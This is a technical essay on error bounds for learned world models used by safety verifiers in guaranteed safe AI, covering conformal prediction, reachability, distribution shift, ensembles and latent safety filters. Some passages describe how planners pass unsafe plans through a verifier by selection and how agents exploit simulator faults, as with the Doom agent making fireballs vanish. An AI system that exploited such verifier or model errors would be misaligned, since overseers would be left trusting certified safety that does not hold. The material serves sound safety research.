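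Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then trained one with about 67,000 parameters to imitate the first. After 89 hours of computing, they had certified that the small network stays within 0.6 of the large one. If the large network had learned something false about the Lorenz system, the small one could repeat the error and still be certified.

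Even so, such certificates could be useful for guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a black-box simulator low because nobody can read it. But if experts have audited a set of equations, and a network provably stays within a small distance of them, the network can serve as a fast stand-in for the equations without anyone needing to read it.

Without equations for the machine, the methods have nothing to compare the network with. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that they don't strictly need a formula for $f$, only its value at the centre of each box and a limit on how fast it can change in between. Engineers can get the values by running the machine and measuring, but the limit has to come from somewhere else.

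## Where can a trustworthy bound on model error come from?

Power grids are another case where engineers can check a surrogate against equations they trust. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) did this for neural networks that predict how electricity flows through a grid. For test grids with up to 200 nodes, they computed upper limits on how far a neural network could deviate from the standard power-flow equations under any load the grid could feasibly carry.

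For many machines, engineers have only recordings, not equations that accurate. Recordings show the surrogate's error only at the measured points, so a bound that covers every other point requires an assumption. Control engineers mostly use one of four: the error changes slowly from point to point, the machine's behaviour is smooth in a specified sense, future runs resemble past ones, or the measured runs include nearly the worst that can happen.

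### Errors everywhere and errors on average

The four assumptions don't all lead to the same kind of bound. Some give the uniform error bound that carries a proof over to the machine, which holds at every state and action in a region $D$. Others give only an average-case error bound, which holds with high probability for inputs drawn from some distribution $P$:

$$\Pr_{(x,u)\sim P}\big(\|f(x,u)-\hat f(x,u)\| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

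Here $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate, the share of inputs on which the error may exceed $\varepsilon$. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction for surrogates that predict how well a simulated system meets its specification. They say a uniform bound is hard to obtain in general, so they use an average-case bound.

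The average-case bound is much weaker. It doesn't limit the size of the misses, which may all lie in one small region of $D$. It also holds only for inputs drawn from $P$, so if the loop starts to produce inputs from a different distribution, $\alpha$ no longer describes how often the model misses.

### Sampling, with a limit on how fast the error changes

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, get a uniform bound from data by assuming that the surrogate's error can't change too abruptly. Let $L$ now be a Lipschitz constant of the error, which means that moving a distance $r$ within $D$ changes $f-\hat f$ by at most $Lr$. Let $b$ be the largest distance from any point in $D$ to the nearest data point, and $e$ the largest error at any data point. The error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest data point plus $L$ times the distance to it, so

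$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e.$$

In their one-variable illustration, $L$ is 0.192, $b$ is 0.363 and $e$ is 0.116, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.186.

The number of measurements needed to keep $b$ small grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a region one unit wide in every variable, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs 10 points for one variable, 10⁶ for six, and 10²⁰ for twenty. At a billion measurements a second, 10²⁰ measurements would take more than 3,000 years. Even then, $b$ would be 0.22, compared with 0.05 for one variable, because the diagonal of a grid cell gets longer with every added dimension.

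Knuth and colleagues therefore bound the error only within a trusted domain, which consists of balls around data points. Their planner stays far enough from the domain's edge that an error of size $\varepsilon$ can't push the system out. They demonstrate this with learned models of a quadrotor and a seven-joint robot arm. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), the bound grows with distance from the training points, so a planner can favour regions where the error is low.

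$L$ is harder to establish. No finite set of measurements can do it, because the error might rise steeply between two measured points. Knuth and colleagues estimate $L$ statistically. They draw many batches of random pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch, fit a distribution to these maxima, and take the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's endpoint. The stated confidence is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The full method needs three such constants, so if each estimate is high enough with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability about 86%.

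This works well for a robot arm, where the forces vary gradually with the joint angles. It can fail badly where conditions change abruptly. If every sample comes from asphalt, the estimated slope describes only asphalt, however many samples there are, and the error may change more in one step onto gravel than it did across the whole paved lane. The method also requires the real system to be deterministic, because if the same input produces two different outputs, the slope between them is infinite.

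### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process handles noise better. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its user chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Given some measurements, it provides a predicted value $\mu(x)$ at every point and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ around it. If the true function is no rougher than the kernel allows, there are theorems of the form

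$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in } D, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ depends on the noise, the data and an assumed limit on how complicated $f$ is. The bound is uniform, but its width varies, so it can be tight near the data and loose elsewhere, which suits a verifier well.

A small case shows how much work the kernel does. A common choice has a length scale $\ell$, roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably. Set the standard deviation to 1 before any measurement, and take a single exact measurement at zero. Then

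$$\sigma(x) = \sqrt{1-e^{-x^2/\ell^2}}.$$

One metre from the measurement, $\sigma$ is 0.80 if $\ell$ is 1 metre but 0.10 if $\ell$ is 10 metres. An engineer who picks the longer scale for a function that varies over 1 metre will report an uncertainty eight times too small. With a fixed kernel, $\sigma$ depends on where the measurements are and not on their values, so even a measurement far from the prediction doesn't increase it. In practice people fit $\ell$ to the data, which helps but assumes that the function is about as smooth in unmeasured places as in measured ones.

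Knuth and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty in a Gaussian-process model grows without bound over a long plan unless a feedback controller is already available to contain it.

Fan and colleagues rely less on Gaussian processes. They use one to help divide a large region of operating conditions into smaller ones, but the guarantee comes from conformal prediction. A badly chosen kernel therefore makes the intervals wide rather than invalid.

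### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no smoothness. An engineer sets aside $m$ runs that played no part in training, measures the surrogate's error on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error at position

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list. It works because of a symmetry. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, then its error is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. With 99 calibration runs, the chance that the new run has the largest error of all 100 is at most 1%. The largest of the 99 measured errors is therefore a 99% bound. With 98 runs, $k$ would be 99 and the list would be too short, so 99 is the minimum. A 99.99% bound takes at least 9,999 runs.

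The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so the bound from any particular set may cover less. With 99 runs, there is about a 5% chance that the bound covers less than 97% of future runs.

Plain testing needs about as much data. If a system failed in 0.1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An AI system that takes a million actions a day could satisfy that bound and still fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

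Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, combine conformal prediction with reachable sets. They train a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, compute the network's reachable set, and enlarge it by a conformal error bound. They measure the error of a run by taking the largest error over all variables and time steps, after scaling each one, so a single bound covers the entire run without the need to add up errors step by step.

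This choice greatly reduces the data needed. The simulated quadcopter has 12 state variables and runs for 100 steps, which makes 1,200 separate predictions. An earlier method bounded each prediction individually and would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs to guarantee that 99.99% of trajectories stay inside the set, whereas Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000.

### Widening a brake model until it encloses the measurements

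Reachset conformance also starts from the measured runs, but it changes the model instead of adding a margin to its output. Engineers add uncertain terms to the model and widen their ranges until the reachable sets contain every measured run, while trying to keep those sets as small as possible.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 kilometres an hour, all at a commanded pressure of 54 bar. The recordings covered 100 steps of 0.015 seconds. The stops differed in temperature and in the condition of the brake disk, which was wet in one stop and had corroded before another.

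Lützow and colleagues then treated the hydraulic unit, which turns a commanded pressure into a real one, as a black box. A network with 16 hidden neurons learned to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured and ten commanded pressures. They added 18 uncertain terms: one at each hidden neuron, one at the network's output and one at the pressure reading. The smallest sufficient ranges were zero for 16 of these terms, ±1.74 for one hidden neuron and ±0.34 for the pressure reading. With these ranges, the sets enclosed all eight measured pressure curves.

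The sets were wider than those of a physics-based model of the unit that used the same brake data. Lützow and colleagues show this in plots, without giving a ratio, and attribute the extra width to the network's approximation error. When they connected the network to a separate model of the friction between pad and disk, its predictions of braking torque were again less precise than those of the physics-based model.

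Enclosing eight runs doesn't mean enclosing the ninth. The computation stops widening the ranges as soon as the most extreme measured run fits, so a slightly more extreme run can fall outside. Lützow and colleagues give a formula for the expected share of future runs that the sets will contain:

$$\text{expected coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{number of fitted ranges}}{\text{number of runs} + 1}.$$

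With 18 ranges and 8 runs, the right-hand side is −1, so the formula guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would take 1,799 runs. With a single range it would take 99, the same number as for conformal prediction. The network was also trained on the eight runs later used to calibrate it, so their fit doesn't test the model. Lützow and colleagues did run a small test of the physics-based model. They fitted its six ranges to six of the runs, and the resulting sets also enclosed the other two. For six ranges and six runs, the formula guarantees 14% coverage.

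Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, under more varied conditions and with varied commands, because the formula covers only future runs exchangeable with the recorded ones. For example, a driver who pumps the pedal produces a pressure command unlike any of the eight recorded ones.

### Why a new controller needs new data

The controller also has to stay the same, because it helps determine which states the system visits and therefore which errors appear in the calibration data. If a surrogate is wrong only during emergency stops, it will look accurate until a new controller starts making them.

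The brake bench is an example on real hardware. Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain of the pressure controller, so that it reacted twice as strongly to a deviation, and recorded another run. Pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the run was partly outside the physics-based model's sets. To enclose the run, they had to increase one range from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73.

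*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) shows that a world model can be entirely wrong about a region of the environment with almost no effect on its average error. In the paper's example, the policy that collects the data almost never takes the action that leads to that region. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, but the true reward is negative, so a policy planned in the model goes straight to the region.

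The remedy is to change the policy a little at a time. The new policy may choose each action with at most $C$ times its old probability, where $C$ is between 1 and 2, and at least $2-C$ times. Any particular kind of run over $T$ steps then becomes at most $C^T$ times as likely. With $C = 1.01$ and 50 steps, a miss rate of 1% rises to at most about 1.6%. With $C = 1.2$, the factor is about 9,000 and the guarantee is vacuous. If a controller without randomness changes its action, no finite $C$ exists because the new action previously had probability zero, so the guarantee does not carry over wherever the action changes.

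Delgrange and colleagues prove that the policy improves under such limits, and their algorithm matched or beat strong baselines on a suite of Atari games. But the method learns by acting in the real environment after every small change, which is easy to do in a video game.

### How much drift a statistical bound can take

Even with the same controller, the world can change between calibration and use. Hashemi and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Call it $\tau$. If a set covers a share $1-\alpha$ of runs before the change, it covers at least

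$$1-\alpha-\tau$$

afterwards. To guarantee 99% after a shift, one must therefore calibrate for more than 99% beforehand, and once $\tau$ reaches 0.01 no calibration is strict enough.

That tolerance is small. If one journey in 1,000 was on a wet road during calibration but one in five is wet in autumn, $\tau$ is about 0.2. Since the model might be wrong on every wet journey, the method can't guarantee more than about 80%, no matter how many dry runs the engineers collected.

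Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction by making the random disturbances in their simulations larger. For the quadcopter, a set calibrated to 95% still guarantees 80% coverage at a shift of 0.15 and 70% at 0.25. In both cases, the sets contained all 10,000 test runs because the reachability calculation rounds outwards. The margin was smaller for a second, unstable system, where they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.10 to about 0.14. Ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 77% then covered only about 56% of runs. The corrected method covered 96%, but to guarantee 77% it had to start from a set calibrated to 99.5%.

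The correction also requires knowing $\tau$. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories, which was possible because their "real" system was another simulation. An engineer with that many runs of a real machine could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the correction.

People complicate the problem because they react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car among pedestrians. The car's plan depends on how far pedestrians may stray from their predicted paths, but that distance changes with the plan, so a bound obtained under one plan is not valid for the next.

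The method works in rounds. The car starts with a plan that keeps a wide enough safety radius around pedestrians, say 2 metres. It drives many times with that plan, and conformal prediction uses those runs to calculate the radius that would have been enough. Pedestrians might behave differently if the car drives closer to them, so before adopting a tighter plan, the method adds an allowance to the radius equal to a constant times the size of the change in the plan. The car then collects new runs and repeats the procedure. It stays safe in every round, with the stated probability.

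This method requires three things that the calibration runs don't provide: a starting radius already known to be safe, a limit on how sharply pedestrians react, and permission to keep driving among them. The formula also requires many fresh runs in each round, about 600 to support 95% safety at 95% confidence and about 15,000 for 99% safety.

### Foundation world models

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes building calibration into the AI system itself. The agent would learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, with a reliability estimate for each part, and would update these estimates as it gathers data. If the estimated reliability fell too low, the verifier could reject a change of policy or have the agent collect more data. In an unfamiliar setting, a language model would write a small formal program to serve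 as a world model, and a checker would test the program against the specification and report any inconsistencies.

Guaranteed safe AI is a research agenda rather than a working system. Delgrange considers it feasible partly because researchers can already learn world models with "measurable abstraction error". Abstraction error is the difference in behaviour between the real environment and a simplified model of it.

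One of the results cited for this is Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*. They took controllers for five small benchmark tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and compressed each environment into a finite model that a verifier can search exhaustively. The cart's model has 512 states. They bound the average difference in behaviour between environment and model by

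$$\frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_R$ is the average error in predicted rewards, $L_P$ the average error in predicted next states, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Both errors can be estimated from runs with a stated confidence, without knowing the environment's equations. In that sense the abstraction error really is measurable.

The measured values are too large to be useful, though. For the cart, $L_R$ is at most 0.005 and $L_P$ at most 0.40. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used for verification, the bound is about 40 for the cart and ranges from about 15 to 68 across the five tasks. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so these bounds don't limit how far the real failure rate might be from the verified one, which for the cart was a discounted 3%. $L_P$ would have to be some 4,000 times smaller to guarantee that the cart's real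 rate is within one percentage point of that figure. The compressed controllers performed about as well as the originals in the real environment, so the models are probably much better than the bounds suggest, but that is a judgement from testing, which the certificate was supposed to replace.

The bound is also an average over the states that one controller visits, so it no longer holds when the controller changes. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimators often assume fixed data distributions or fully explored state spaces. The proposal gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data. This seems right, although it makes the robot safer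 by restricting what it can do. It is the same idea as the trusted domain of Knuth and colleagues, applied in a new setting.

### Markets, people and software networks

The formulas can also be used for systems other than machines. One could calibrate a world model of a market on past prices, just as one calibrates a brake model on past stops. But whether the assumptions hold differs between the three.

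Software networks lack smoothness. One wrong character in a configuration file can take down a working service, so a Lipschitz constant would be useless and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel would be wrong. However, operators can run a service thousands of times in a test environment, which suits conformal prediction and conformance. Lützow and colleagues also prove that if each part's model encloses that part's behaviour, the connected model encloses the behaviour of the connected system, and the coverage formula adds up the fitted ranges. Teams could therefore test their services separately, provided each service receives the same sort of inputs in its tests as in the full network. This condition fails during an outage, when other services may flood a failed one with repeated requests that no isolated test contained.

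Comparable history is scarce in markets. A bound that fails on at most one trading day in 10,000 needs 9,999 earlier days, which is about 40 years of trading. Few people would call a trading day from 40 years ago exchangeable with tomorrow. Turbulent days also come in clusters, so even last month's prices may be a poor guide to this week's. An AI system that trades in large amounts also moves the prices it predicts. Institutions can set some limits by rule. An exchange that halts trading after a large fall caps how far prices can drop before the halt. A verifier could use that cap without estimating anything, although prices may still jump when trading resumes.

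For people, the difficulty is justifying a limit on their reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can assume one for pedestrians because a person on foot can only move so far in a second, but no comparable limit applies to what someone does after reading a message. A small change in wording may have no effect, or it may lead the reader to sell a house. People also respond differently to the same message on different days, which rules out methods that need a deterministic system. Conformal prediction can handle this randomness, so it could support modest claims about large numbers of similar exchanges, such as how often customers misread a standard letter.

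All the statistical methods need many earlier cases of the same kind. A bank that answers a million routine questions has them, but a government deciding whether to adopt an AI system's plan for reorganizing its electricity market doesn't have 99 earlier reorganizations to calibrate on. Even if it did, the new plan would probably differ from all of them.

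## Why do learned models make chosen plans look safer than they are?

Suppose the government did have records of 99 earlier reorganizations, and that a world model calibrated on them was rarely far off. An AI system could then draft a hundred new plans and propose the one that the model rates as safest. The calibration describes typical plans, but this plan was selected for its rating, and it may have ranked first because the model underestimated its risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise explains that prediction errors can lead to unsafe decisions because a planner that searches for good outcomes can settle on actions that the model is too optimistic about. A model is *optimistic* about a plan when it predicts a safer outcome than the real system delivers. This can happen with the chosen plan even if the model's errors average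 out to zero over all plans.

### A hundred unsafe plans

Suppose a surrogate predicts a plan's margin, which is the distance by which a car stops short of an obstacle. A negative margin means a collision. The prediction error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the verifier accepts a plan if its predicted margin is positive. A plan with a true margin of −2 metres therefore passes only if the error is above +2 metres, which has a probability of 2.3%.

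That is a decent check for a single plan. But if the AI system proposes 100 plans that are all this bad, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 90\%.$$

Over all 100 plans the average error is still about zero. For a plan that passes, it is about +2.4 metres.

The AI system can come across the model's errors without looking for them, because in the gate that Ammann describes, a rejected plan presumably leads to another proposal. With plans like these, the chance of at least one false pass reaches one half after about 30 proposals.

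The example assumes the harsh case in which every plan is unsafe. Suppose instead that the true margins also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best-looking of 100 plans then has a predicted margin of about 3.5 metres and a true margin of about 1.8 metres on average. It is still the right plan to prefer, although its predicted margin is too high to rely on. So selection does the most damage when safe plans are rare. It does less damage when the model's errors are correlated across plans. If the 100 plans are small variations on one plan, the model makes nearly the same error on all of them, and the chance of a false pass stays close to 2.3%.

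Selecting among plans does not weaken a uniform error bound. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every plan, and the verifier accepts only plans with a predicted margin above $\varepsilon$, then every accepted plan has a positive true margin, no matter how many plans the system proposed or how it chose among them.

An average-case bound lacks this protection. If it fails for 1% of plans, the probability that it fails for at least one of 100 independent plans is 63%, and plans whose safety the model greatly overestimates are especially likely to pass. To be 99% sure that the bound holds for all 100, engineers can lower its failure rate to 0.01% per plan, but this requires about a hundred times as many calibration runs. They also have to fix the number of plans in advance.

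### An agent that made fireballs vanish

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained agents entirely inside that imitation. Some agents found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which works in the actual game.

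When the network's predictions had almost no randomness, the agent survived for about 2,090 time steps in the simulator but only about 190 in the game, slightly fewer than a player pressing buttons at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator more random so that the agent couldn't rely on any particular error. At the best setting, it survived for about 920 steps in the simulator and 1,090 in the game. With still more randomness, both figures fell to around 750.

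Researchers call this *model exploitation*, though it isn't deliberate. Training tries many policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that score well, and in a faulty simulator some policies score well because of the faults.

### Few crashes in the training data

A model's predictions can also be too optimistic for plans that nobody selected. Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, because people record robots to teach them tasks and often discard the failures. A network trained on these recordings can predict them well by learning that a cup near a gripper usually ends up in the box, whatever the exact commands were.

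Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, express this as a product:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \cdot p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}).$$

One factor in the model's prediction describes what usually happens in similar scenes, and only the other depends on the robot's commands. If the first factor dominates, the model predicts success even for commands that would make the robot drop a cup.

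To test whether video world models predict failures, researchers took successful robot manipulations, kept the opening image and changed the commands in one of six ways that should cause a failure, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. Across 12 model configurations, the predicted video correctly showed a failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases, and nine configurations scored below 50%. Further training on demonstrations from one humanoid robot raised a small model's success at showing normally commanded tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score on failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. A version with seven times as many parameters did worse on failures, scoring 12.8% both before and after this training.

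MiraBench assumes that the altered commands would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered commands in the same kinds of ways but also executed them. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. Some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors may therefore have been correct, depending on how severe its alterations were.

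But the problem remains when the failures are verified. On the other 484 runs, which did fail, a released world model gave an average success value of 0.601, compared with 0.603 for the original, successful versions of the same runs. The model practically ignored the difference in commands. In a pick-and-place task with a cup on a real robot arm, a video model adapted to the scene with successful demonstrations produced success-like predictions for 65 of 71 verified failures. The automatic image comparison behind this figure somewhat overcounts such predictions. In a smaller sample, it classed 13 of 15 predictions as success-like, while human raters saw success in 8.

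The obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data. Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration, keep its commands up to some point, alter the rest, run the altered sequence and record what happens. They then continue training the model on both the failures and the altered runs that succeeded. On the real arm, the model predicted success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 new failures before this training and 10 of 30 after it. In the simulated tasks, the share of optimistic predictions fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run.

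How the training failures were produced seems to affect how well the model separates successful runs from failed ones. With 140 altered demonstrations, its values for the two differed by 0.124, compared with only 0.014 with 140 failures from the robot's own policy. Altered demonstrations may be more useful because they show how two sets of commands lead to different results from the same starting point, although the two groups also contained different kinds of failure.

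Reduced optimism alone doesn't show that such a repair worked, because a model that predicts failure for everything is never optimistic. On another set of tasks, the repaired model was optimistic about only 2.5% of the failures but also classed 99% of the successes as failures. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit when they used a repaired model to choose the best of several candidate actions, which is the use that matters most here. Their method also requires someone to cause the failures, which is practical for dropping a cup 90 times but not for blacking out a city to improve a model of its grid.

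Thin training data can leave out failures, and it can also make a model's predictions false. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated in situations with little training data. In Pong, for instance, the model could put the ball back into play after a point had been scored. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it could place the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a different maze from the training data. A planner using that model would find a path that looks clear but runs through a wall in the actual maze.

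### Success rates in video models and on real robots

If learned models were always optimistic by the same amount, engineers could subtract a constant. Comparisons with real robots show errors in both directions.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) is the largest comparison. The team ran eight versions of a robot policy inside a video model and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on two-armed robots. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its model underestimated how often a real arm completed its task. One reason may be that the model sometimes didn't reproduce the way real policies keep trying after a failed attempt. Its training data also included about 19,000 failures in some 95,600 runs, far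 more failures than in a typical collection of demonstrations.

Other comparisons found that learned models were too optimistic. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that video models used as baselines often overestimated success on physical robots. Two further comparisons used software simulators instead of hardware. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed failed grasps succeeding, and its predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 7.1 points with a model trained to follow actions more faithfully. In *GroundedDream* (2026), the overestimates were largest for the weakest policies, so bad policies looked more like good ones. Ctrl-World was one of the models that overestimated success, although it had been too pessimistic in its developers' own tests.

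*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) may explain some of this. The paper's model underestimated success for actions from the policy that had generated its training data, and overestimated it for unfamiliar actions. The researchers checked this in a software simulator, so it may not hold for every robot. Where it does hold, a planner using the model would give unfamiliar plans an undeserved advantage over familiar ones.

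A model that ranks policies correctly may still misjudge individual plans. A policy's success rate averages over many scenes, so errors on individual scenes partly cancel out. They don't cancel out this way when a planner picks one plan for one scene.

Making the surrogate pessimistic on average doesn't remove the selection effect either. Suppose the surrogate in the car example underestimates every margin by an extra metre. A plan that is 2 metres short now needs an error of at least +3 metres to pass, and the chance that at least one of 100 such plans passes drops from 90% to 13%. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 74%.

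### Penalties for uncertainty

A better remedy is to be pessimistic where the model is likely to be wrong. Two methods from 2020 did this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. In MOPO, Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues train the agent inside a learned model but reduce its reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The planner then chooses a plan that depends on doubtful predictions only if its predicted reward is much higher than that of a well-understood plan.

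MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses a hard cutoff instead. It trains several models and compares their predictions. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends with a large negative reward, so the agent learns to stay in familiar states.

If $u$ is at least as large as the true error at every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, then the penalized score is a lower bound on the real score for every plan, however it was chosen. But such a $u$ is a uniform error bound, which is hard to get. In practice, $u$ comes from the learned models themselves.

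### When all the models share an error

Disagreement within an *ensemble* is the usual warning that a learned model's prediction may be unreliable. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions agree where data is plentiful, because all the networks fit it. Where data is sparse, the networks extrapolate differently, so their predictions diverge.

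Averaging over an ensemble also weakens the selection effect, provided that the networks make different errors. In the car example, suppose the verifier uses the average prediction of five models:

| Prediction used | One unsafe plan passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.3% | 90% |
| Average of five models with independent errors | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| Average of five models, half of the error variance shared | 0.5% | 39% |
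| Average of infinitely many models, half of the error variance shared | 0.2% | 21% |

Adding more models can't remove the errors they all share, and disagreement between the models doesn't reveal those errors. Networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share errors. If every recording comes from a dry road, five models trained on them will all predict dry-road braking in the rain and agree closely.

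*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler failure in the Dreamer family of world models, which compress camera images into a short code, called a latent state, and predict how it changes. Berger and colleagues trained five predictors of the next latent state and followed predictions for 50 steps in four simulated movement tasks. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among the predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones.

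The predictions may drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where the five predictors naturally agree. This explanation rests on visual inspection, so it is an observation rather than a firm finding. But the predicted rewards were measured, and they were systematically too high, perhaps because the well-known regions tend to contain successful behaviour. In the other kind of model, which predicts physical quantities directly, long predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and uncertainty stayed high. A penalty based on disagreement can therefore work for models that predict physical quantities directly, but shrink in the first kind just as the errors grow.

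### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Latent safety filters apply these ideas to robots that see through cameras. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced the basic version in 2025, and Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how it works:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and commands, with a label for each visible failure.
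2. Train a function $\ell(z)$ that is negative if the latent state $z$ is a failure.
3. Compute a safety value $V(z)$, which measures how close the robot will come to failure from $z$ even if it acts as safely as it can.
4. Before each command, predict the next latent state. If its safety value is above a small threshold, let the command through. Otherwise, carry out the safest available command instead.

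Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. The filter combines the gate of guaranteed safe AI with a backup controller, though without a proof.

At every step, the maximum in this formula selects the action with the best predicted outcome, even if that action looks good only because of an error. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car steering into a forbidden region that never appeared in the training data. In the predicted images, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place, so the filter rates that path as safe.

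Their remedy is to count unfamiliar states as failures. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state, measure how much its members disagree, and use conformal prediction on held-out runs to set a threshold. When they compute $V$, they count any predicted step with disagreement above the threshold as a failure, so the robot turns away early from actions that would lead to one.

They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions. Failures fell from 41% with no filter to 30% with the basic filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also intervened more often, 38% of the time rather than 7%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. When they used the noise predicted by the ensemble instead of its disagreement, which is essentially MOPO's measure of uncertainty,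 25% of runs failed. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the basic one.

The conformal threshold guarantees a limit on how often the filter raises an alarm over familiar movements. The guarantee does not cover how often a dangerous movement goes unnoticed, because the calibration runs contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong in a state that counts as familiar.

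### Correcting the safety estimate during operation

Cao and Bansal (2026) built such a case in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The camera images and commands still look familiar there, so the ensemble's disagreement is about the same inside the zone as outside. The filter from Seo and colleagues doesn't react in time, and the car hits an obstacle.

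Another existing filter adapts its threshold by comparing the safety value with that value's training target. This filter also fails, because the value and the target come from the same faulty model and can be consistent with each other while the car speeds towards the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's method compares predictions with observations:

1. After each step, measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image.
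2. Use the recent distances to choose a radius $q$. If the latest distance was larger than the current radius, make the next radius larger, and otherwise let it shrink. An upper limit from calibration runs keeps it from growing too far.
3. Predict the next latent state $\hat z$ and search for the lowest safety value within the radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

4. If this lowest value is at or below the threshold, hand over to the backup controller.

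In the slippery zone, the measured distance jumps immediately, the radius grows, and the car turns away in time. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. This is a runtime monitor whose readings also change the safety check.

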